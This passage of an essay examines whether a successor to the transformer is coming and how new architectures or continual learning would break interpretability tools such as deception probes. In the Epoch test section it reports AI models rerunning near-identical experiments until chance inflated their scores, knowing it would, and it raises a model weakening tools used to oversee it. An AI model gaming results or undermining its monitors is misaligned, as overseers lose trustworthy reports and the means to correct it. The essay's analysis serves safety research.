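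Sakana tested the design on tasks such as recognising images and solving mazes, not as a general language model, so there is no evidence on whether it could compete with transformers on language. It would be one of the larger changes here for interpretability, because researchers could no longer work out from a single activation what the rest of the model will read. They could still fit probes to the synchronisation values, and they could use the output the model produces after every step much like a built-in logit lens.

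### Core Automation and Mobius are separate projects

On 5 August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 published separate articles about two efforts to move beyond the transformer. One is Core Automation, a company founded by Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. The other is a design called Mobius.

Tworek once expected large-scale reinforcement learning to be the last step needed for AGI. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he now thinks models lack a more basic ability, which is to keep learning after release. They can use new information in a prompt, but they lose it when the context fills up or the conversation ends. What they learn through fine-tuning lasts longer, but fine-tuning needs a lot of data and can damage older abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Tworek wants an architecture with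 its own built-in method of learning. Anil adds that transformers do too little computation before producing each token, and he sees long chains of thought as a workaround.

These are requirements for an architecture, and there is no trained model to compare. According to 机器之心, Tworek and Anil think a successor need not abandon the transformer completely.

Mobius comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026) credits it to the team there and cites Tworek and Anil as background. Neither the article nor the team's own report mentions a link to Core Automation, so there is no good reason to treat Mobius and Core Automation's work as one project.

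*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) argues that a transformer stores knowledge in the wrong places. Each feed-forward layer has its own store, and if a late layer needs a fact stored in an early one, the model has to write a token and start again from the first layer. Mobius combines all the feed-forward layers into one large memory that every attention layer can read. Mobius can refine its internal vectors over several rounds, using only a few layers each time, and then produce several tokens at once.

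The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, one with Mobius and one with a transformer. Mobius reached the transformer's final MMLU score with 62.6% of the data. The team also converted Qwen3.5-35B to Mobius and trained it further on about a trillion tokens. The converted model averaged 67.9 on nine general tests, compared with 65.1 for the original. It was also nearly four times as fast, mainly because it wrote shorter chains of thought.

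The 7-billion comparison is more convincing, because the converted model in the other comparison had extra training that the original did not. Its score on one set of biology tasks rose from 3.8 to 51.4, which looks more like the result of new training data than of a better architecture. The extra training may also partly explain the model's shorter reasoning. In the example that *Intern-S2-Mobius* analyses, Mobius used 516 tokens and Qwen used 2,364, but 1,147 of Qwen's tokens were repeated derivations and checks. Developers could train an ordinary transformer to produce fewer of these.

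Mobius still consists of attention and feed-forward networks, so it should pass the broad test and probably the distance test. It uses less written reasoning, which could matter more for oversight than whether it counts as a transformer.

### Which demands need a new architecture?

Pathway and Core Automation both want models that learn after release, remember what they have learned and reason without writing everything down. Modified transformers already do some of this.

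Reasoning without text is the easiest capability to add to a transformer. Looped transformers do it, and the full-bandwidth transformer does more of it. TypeSafe's Jev doesn't generate text at all, so a chain-of-thought monitor would have nothing to read. But a developer who only wants more hidden computation can keep the transformer.

Lasting memory is partly an engineering problem. Software can save a KV cache or a linear-attention table and load it later, though the cache keeps growing and the table loses detail. A transformer can also save notes as text, which people can read, but it has to find the right note and fit it into its context.

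Learning is the hardest demand to meet, though Kimi K3 has a limited form of it. When Kimi Delta Attention corrects the value v stored under a key k in its table S, it takes exactly one step of gradient descent, with step size β, on the error ½‖v − Sᵀk‖². Each head therefore trains a small linear model on the text as the model processes it. This learning changes only the memory tables, not the model's main weights. BDH-CQ has the same limit, since it updates a memory but leaves its parameters fixed.

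Pathway has also tried adding knowledge by joining models. Kosowski and colleagues took a small English–Spanish model, trained one copy on French and another on Portuguese, and put the neurons of the two copies side by side. Without further training, the merged model translated French to English nearly as well as the French copy (a loss of 0.40 compared with 0.36). It was much worse at translating English to French (0.77 compared with 0.31), and it mixed up the three Romance languages.

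Permanent learning without forgetting may not depend on the architecture. 机器之心, in its otherwise enthusiastic article on Mobius, concedes that forgetting is an old problem in AI and not specific to the transformer. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports their view that forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from their continual backprop algorithm. The algorithm changes how models are trained, so if it works at scale, developers could presumably use it on transformers too.

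### Which tools would survive

The verdicts in this table are expectations based on the designs, and they assume that researchers have full access to the model.

| Tool | Dragon Hatchling | V-JEPA 2 | Continuous Thought Machine | Mobius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, sparse autoencoder | retraining | retraining | retraining, on synchronisation values | retraining, at a fixed round |
| Logit lens | at most retraining of a correction | nothing left to act on | none, as each step has an output | re-derived for vectors that cover several tokens |
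| Activation patching | re-derived for the memory table | none | re-derived for neuron histories | re-derived for vectors that cover several tokens |
| Attribution graph | re-derived | re-derived for an output without words | re-derived, if possible | re-derived for the shared memory |
| Attention-head analysis | re-derived | none | none for reading the input; nothing for links between neurons | none for layers that keep full attention |

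BDH looks manageable because researchers can calculate the weight between any two tokens directly from their neuron activities, as with other linear attention. Mobius would have an unusual advantage if its shared memory really holds most of the model's knowledge, because researchers could look for a fact in one place. However, editing the fact there would affect every layer that uses it.

### When the weights keep changing

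All of these conclusions assume that the model stays the same after researchers have fitted their tools to it. A model that kept updating its weights during use could make the tools unreliable, even if it were an ordinary transformer.

Suppose deceptive activations score, on average, two standard deviations above honest ones along a deception probe's direction. If both groups have bell-shaped scores, the probe's AUROC is 0.92. The model then learns from its users, and its internal direction for deception turns by 60 degrees. The old probe now captures only half of the difference (cos 60°), and its AUROC falls to 0.76, assuming the noise is the same in every direction. At 90 degrees, the probe does no better than guessing. It still outputs probabilities, so its output doesn't reveal the problem.

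Changes to a temporary memory are less of a threat to a probe, because its training data can include activations from many memory states, just as it already includes many prompts. But if the memory persists for months, it may end up in states unlike any that researchers tested. Changing the main weights is worse because it can alter how the model represents everything. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI found that persona features could shift drastically during fine-tuning.

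Developers could refit a probe every night, but they could hardly refit a sparse autoencoder that often, and the work multiplies if each customer's copy of the model learns separately. A company with a million customers might then have a million slightly different models, and its pre-release audit would cover only the version they all started from.

Developers could limit the damage by freezing most of the network and allowing learning only in a small separate component, or by logging every update and rerunning the same tests after each batch. Belrose's reply to Byrnes also applies here, since developers can include continued learning in their safety experiments. But they can't test every experience a released model will have, so a successor that learned permanently from its users would be a bigger problem for fitted tools than most of the changes to attention described in earlier sections.

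### What the large laboratories signal

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors and a leader of Google's Gemini project, moved to OpenAI. 虎嗅's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Shazeer would lead its architecture research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had waited ten years to work with him. In 2024 Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring back Shazeer and some of his colleagues and to license their company's technology.

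Huxiu (虎嗅) takes Shazeer's move to OpenAI as a sign that the company is looking for a successor to the transformer. That may be right, but his job could equally be to improve the transformer. He was an early promoter of mixture-of-experts, which became one of the most useful improvements to it.

Altman has been more explicit. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him telling students that he bets on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", though he did not say that OpenAI had found it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers' gain over LSTMs was about 350-fold at a large 2023 training budget. If Altman meant the comparison literally, he expects a far bigger gain than that of Kimi K3, whose architectural changes, together with better data and training, gave a 2.5-fold gain.

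Startups have their own reasons to promise a replacement for the transformer. In *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, Tworek calls training transformers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic a losing game for a new laboratory. He says large companies prefer the safest route because failed experiments are expensive, and he hopes cheap coding agents will let his company test ideas that others gave up on. He may be right, but a new company would have to bet on something different even if the transformer had years of progress left.

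Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, defended it in a debate in May 2026. Anil and Shazeer, who want a successor, have made practical points that support his side. Anil says that an architecture with better theory is useless if it runs badly on real hardware, and Shazeer has pointed out that improvements in small models often fail to carry over to the largest training runs. None of the designs described here has yet been tried at that scale.

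## Wagers, forecasts and the time left

Jonathan Frankle of Harvard and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech have a bet on the transformer that ends on 1 January 2027. According to Manifold, Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art on most language-processing benchmarks that day, and Rush wins if it doesn't. Frankle will almost certainly win. How long transformers will lead after that is much less certain, and whether they still lead when transformative AI arrives depends mostly on how soon it arrives.

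### What Rush and Frankle bet on

Rush explained his side in an interview with Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*. He had become interested in S4, the state-space model that preceded Mamba, and wondered whether something so unlike a transformer could come to dominate. He had also written a talk on how transformers had changed in their first five years, and concluded that almost nothing in the core design was different. He wanted to know whether that would still be true five years later.

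More generally, Rush thought it would be "a real coincidence" if the architecture that runs fastest on current chips, the transformer, were also the smartest.

Rush still told Potts that he expected to lose, and his reasons make a good case for Frankle's side. A laboratory that trains a very large model has to collect the chips and build the software years ahead, so it avoids major changes even if a better architecture exists. Chip makers may then build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives even harder to try. Rush took the bet because he is optimistic about science and hoped that someone like S4's Albert Gu could come up with something radically new on a small budget.

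That hope partly came true. Gu later developed Mamba with Tri Dao, and Nvidia's Nemotron hybrids now use Mamba-2 for most of their mixing layers. But these layers have spread as parts of models that also use attention, which probably isn't enough for Rush to win.

The terms don't define "Transformer-like". A trader on Manifold asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, and got no clear answer. Rush told Potts that he would have to ask Frankle whether a diffusion model made mostly of self-attention blocks counts.

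The difficult cases may never come up, because the strongest models in December 2026 are closed and outsiders will probably call them transformers by default. If Kimi K3 were in the lead, Frankle should still win, since the model passes both the broad test and the distance test. Rush would have a real argument if the leading model were made mostly of Mamba layers, but no developer has announced such a model.

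### Why the prices differ

Of the several versions of this question on forecasting sites, Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* has the strictest standard for progress. To count, a new architecture must also be significantly better than earlier language models in some important way. Traders gave that a 46% chance.

| Question | Date of price | Chance for the transformer |
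|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: best on most language benchmarks, 1 January 2027 | October 2024 | 72% |
| Metaculus: same question | February 2025 | 90% |
| Metaculus: same question | November 2025 | 98% |
| Manifold: the Rush–Frankle wager | August 2025 | 56% |
| Manifold: same question | April 2026 | 64% |
| Manifold: no change as large as the one from recurrent networks, by 2026 | December 2025 | 97% |
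| Manifold: best public multimodal model, end of 2027 | October 2025 | 63% |
| Manifold: no significant advance in architecture by 2027 | August 2025 | 54% |
| Manifold: first AGI | early February 2026 | 51% |
| Manifold: same question | late February 2026 | 44% |

The two extreme forecasts are so far apart because the questions have different rules and deadlines. Leo Gao's question, which stood at 97%, applies the distance test and counts any result too close to call as a win for the transformer. It also had only weeks left. The question on the first AGI counts Mamba-style layers against the transformer and covers any AGI that arrives before 2049, so the transformer may have to remain in use for decades.

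Differences in wording can't explain the 34-point gap between the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts for 1 January 2027. Manifold's "transformer-like" is if anything looser than Metaculus's "transformer", so Manifold's price should have been higher. A Manifold trader who believed the Metaculus forecast could have bought at 64% in April and expected a profit of about 53% by January. The gap probably lasted mainly because the Manifold market uses play money and has attracted only 129 traders. Some of them may also have worried about how the judge would treat a hybrid.

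The multimodal question has the same problem. Its rules allow recurrent layers, yet it stood at only 63%, with ten traders. The Metaculus figure looks the most accurate for January 2027. None of these prices is recent enough to reflect Kimi K3 or GPT-6 Astra.

### How long the transformer might last

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander roughly estimates how much longer the transformer will last from its age alone. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted n years will probably last about n more. He was answering people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm.

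The calculation treats the present as a random moment in the transformer's reign. Let u be the share of the reign that has already passed, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The transformer is nine years old, so its whole reign will last 9/u years. A successor arrives within t years if 9/u is less than 9 + t, which means u is greater than 9/(9 + t). The chance of that is

P(successor within t years) = 1 − 9/(9 + t) = t/(9 + t)

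Alexander also considers a shift as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, so the 9 becomes 16. For comparison, the last column below assumes a fixed risk of one in nine every year.

| Years from now | Successor as important as the transformer | Shift as large as deep learning | Fixed risk of 1/9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% | 11% |
| 2 | 18% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 30% |
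| 5 | 36% | 24% | 45% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% | 65% |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another such shift should give it about a 25% chance of coming within three to five years.

### Testing the assumptions

The exact shape of the curve hardly affects the forecast for the next two years, as the last column shows. The start date affects it a little more. Counting from Bahdanau's 2014 attention paper would make the design 12 years old and cut the one-year chance to 8%. There has been only one earlier switch, so history provides little evidence. The recurrent translators that the transformer replaced had led for less than three years, but the field was much younger then, and far less money had been invested in them.

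A bigger problem is that calendar years may be the wrong unit. Suppose research effort has grown by 30% a year since 2017. The past nine years then contain only 3.45 years of work at today's pace, and the next year will add 1.14. If discoveries depend on effort, the chance of a successor within a year is

1.14 / (3.45 + 1.14) ≈ 25%

which is two and a half times as high as before. On the other hand, the easiest discoveries usually come first, so each new one takes more work. Alexander thinks the two effects have roughly cancelled out in other fields, and expects AI to move faster than Lindy's law predicts because its research workforce is growing so quickly. That could be right, although all this extra effort has not yet produced a successor.

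Alexander's essay also argues the other way. He says laboratories don't need a new paradigm, and won't risk pursuing one, while transformers still turn more computing power into better results. If progress stalled, he says, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had. Rush expects to lose his bet for a similar reason. Alexander's argument implies that the chance of replacement depends less on the transformer's age than on whether scaling stops working.

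The formula also counts only a successor as important as the transformer, which matches the distance test, and excludes hybrids and sparse attention. Under the narrow test, Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 already don't count as transformers.

### Early and late forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made one of the earliest forecasts for the AI Futures Project. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could have the best human team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, a milestone closer to transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it.

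Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been under 4% in their most aggressive model.

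The forecast moved this far in three months and could move back. The forecasters' extrapolations also range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a late forecast from a survey of its expert panel, LEAP. Most of the experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) says the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The survey ran in April and May 2026, before METR's report.

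Combining these dates with Alexander's curve gives very different answers. A single date leaves out the chance that transformative AI comes much later, so the table also spreads each forecast over several dates. These spreads are only illustrations, and the AI Futures Project and LEAP did not publish them.

| When transformative AI arrives | Chance of an equal successor first |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 11% |
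| 50% in one year, 30% in three, 20% in ten | 23% |
| In two years | 18% |
| 2050 | 73% |
| 25% in nine years, 50% in 24, 25% in 50 | 70% |

The disagreement about timelines therefore matters far more than the details of the curve. Manifold's 44% chance that the first AGI will be a transformer falls in between, and would fit AGI arriving in about eleven years. That probability is low partly because of the market's rule against state-space layers.

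The early forecast deserves more weight than the late one. Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

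The early figures may also be too high, because the table treats the transformer's survival and the arrival of transformative AI as independent when they are linked. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, it will probably be because current models kept improving, and Alexander expects laboratories to avoid new paradigms in that situation. A stall would delay transformative AI and also make a replacement more likely. This suggests that the chance of a replacement is well under 11% if AI becomes transformative by the end of 2027.

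But that holds only until the first superhuman AI researcher. As Mowshowitz stresses, people use "timelines" for several different events, and time may pass between an AI that can take over research and one that changes the world. If those AI researchers worked ten times as fast as people for six months, they would do five years' worth of research, and by Alexander's formula the chance of a successor would be about a third. Large training runs would still take weeks or months, so the real speed-up might be smaller. Even so, transformers could do the research that leads to a first transformative system with a different architecture.

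### From paper to leading model

Moonshot AI published Kimi Linear in October 2025 and released K3 nine months later, in July 2026. Geiping and colleagues published their looped transformer about nineteen months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which may also loop. Alexander points out that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that the computing power exists, a lab willing to bet on a new design could train a very large version quickly.

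These short gaps come from designs that succeeded, and both had long histories. Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed linear attention in 2020, six years before K3, and the Universal Transformer looped its layers in 2018. Mamba has been public since 2023, but no developer has announced a purely recurrent frontier model. Nine to nineteen months is therefore the time from a refined version to a leading model, and a completely new idea might need years of refinement first. Moonshot also had the advantage of developing both Kimi Linear and K3 itself.

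If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027 and the lag is nine months, a new design has to be finished by the end of March 2027. With a nineteen-month lag, it had to be public by the end of May 2026. A short timeline therefore leaves room mainly for designs that already exist, such as hybrids, sparse attention, loops and text diffusion, and most of these modify the transformer.

There are a few ways around this. OpenAI or Google may have a better architecture that they haven't published, since labs now keep much of their designs secret. Developers can also avoid training from scratch by converting a finished model, as Google DeepMind did when it turned Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma.

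The lag lowers Alexander's estimate less than one might expect, because it also applies to the recent past. If a successor needs 18 months to reach a leading model, one published in 2025 or 2026 might not have been recognised yet. In that case, only the transformer's first 7.5 years are known to have passed without a successor, and the chance of seeing one in a leading model within the next year is 1/8.5, or 12%. That successor would have to be a design that somebody already has.

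### Can AI find the next architecture?

All of this could change if AI takes over the search. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could do a whole project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours but no internet access. They had to beat a strong baseline by inventing a way to train a finished model further. Epoch compared their results with those of a method humans had recently developed, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen this method.

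Sol's method slowed training, and after Epoch corrected for this, it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. It also seemed to copy earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and transcripts show that they had correctly predicted this would inflate their results. Two newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still couldn't fully match its result, so the models had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

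This was one task, and it involved a training method rather than an architecture. Architecture search is easier in one way, because researchers can score each candidate by its loss for a given amount of compute. Owen and Bye note that AI can already optimise a clearly defined measure. But the best designs may show their advantage only in large models, so a search that rewards gains in tiny models could miss them.

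Published automated searches, such as Jet-Nemotron's, have mostly rearranged known parts. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, but that workshop accepts 70% of submissions. This shows that AI can complete the whole process, but it is little evidence of whether AI can find something as important as the transformer.

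AI may help new architectures sooner by writing the software they need. A better design can lose to the transformer because its code is slower. Moonshot AI gave several models up to 24 hours each to speed up low-level GPU code, including the code for K3's linear attention and Attention Residuals. K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot ran this test itself, but the result fits its report that an early version of K3 did most of this work for K3's release.

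K3 went further in two demonstrations. It wrote a compiler for GPU programs that matched or beat a widely used one on the benchmarks K3's compiler supported. In a 48-hour run without help, it also designed a small chip for a tiny model with K3's architecture. The chip worked in simulation, which is still far from manufacturing a working chip. But if AI can produce fast code for an unfamiliar design in days, the hardware and software advantages that Rush expected to protect the transformer will shrink.

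### Would AI port the tools as quickly?

White-box tools could benefit from the same help, depending on how much an architecture change breaks them. If a tool needs only retraining, an agent can run the existing procedure and check the result on held-out data. Most changes in today's leading open-weight models require only retraining or a moderate re-derivation. Deriving an attention table for a new kind of linear layer, for example, is a well-defined math problem that AI should be good at.

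AI would probably help least where a tool has nothing left to act on, because researchers would then need a new method, and Epoch's test suggests that AI is still weak at inventing methods. The misleading write-ups are an even bigger concern here than in ordinary research, because a broken probe still produces scores. An agent that picked the best of many random results could make a useless tool look reliable. People would still have to test each tool by intervention and consider whether a model has any reason to weaken tools that developers will use on it or its successors.

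Faster research may not help much either, because if AI doubles the pace of both architecture research and interpretability, interpretability tools remain just as far behind. Researchers adapted many of these tools to Mamba within about a year of its publication, even though no frontier laboratory depended on the result. If a new architecture reached a leading model nine to nineteen months after its paper, they would have about enough time to do that again, provided someone started when the paper appeared. Outsiders can't start early on an architecture that a company keeps secret until release or never describes.

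### Byrnes's case for a different paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who criticised the white-box argument in 2023, expects the most dangerous AI to come from a different kind of learning. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the brain's cortex. He considers this algorithm different from language models and more powerful. If transformative AI needs something like it, transformers will not be enough, and the transformer's age is weak evidence about when it will be replaced.

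Alexander replies to this type of view in his essay, though he names Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus rather than Byrnes. He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is necessary, but denies that this makes AGI distant. A brain-like learning algorithm might be as large a shift as deep learning, and the curve gives a shift of that size a 24% chance of happening within five years. Alexander also thinks AGI would very likely still use neural networks, since the brain is one. In that case, gradient-based training might survive even if many tools for interpreting transformers did not. Byrnes would probably disagree about the training, because he has argued that the brain changes its desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent.

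METR's findings support another reply. If language models are already speeding up AI research, they could become transformative themselves, or could find the brain-like algorithm sooner than people would. Either way, Byrnes could still be right about which kind of learning is more powerful. In the second case, language models would do the research that leads to the kind of system Byrnes expects.

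Byrnes's scenario would be the hardest for white-box tools. Hybrids and looped models came out in small open-weight versions first, so researchers could practise on those. If the new algorithm became powerful soon after someone discovered it, researchers might have no earlier model on which to rebuild their tools.
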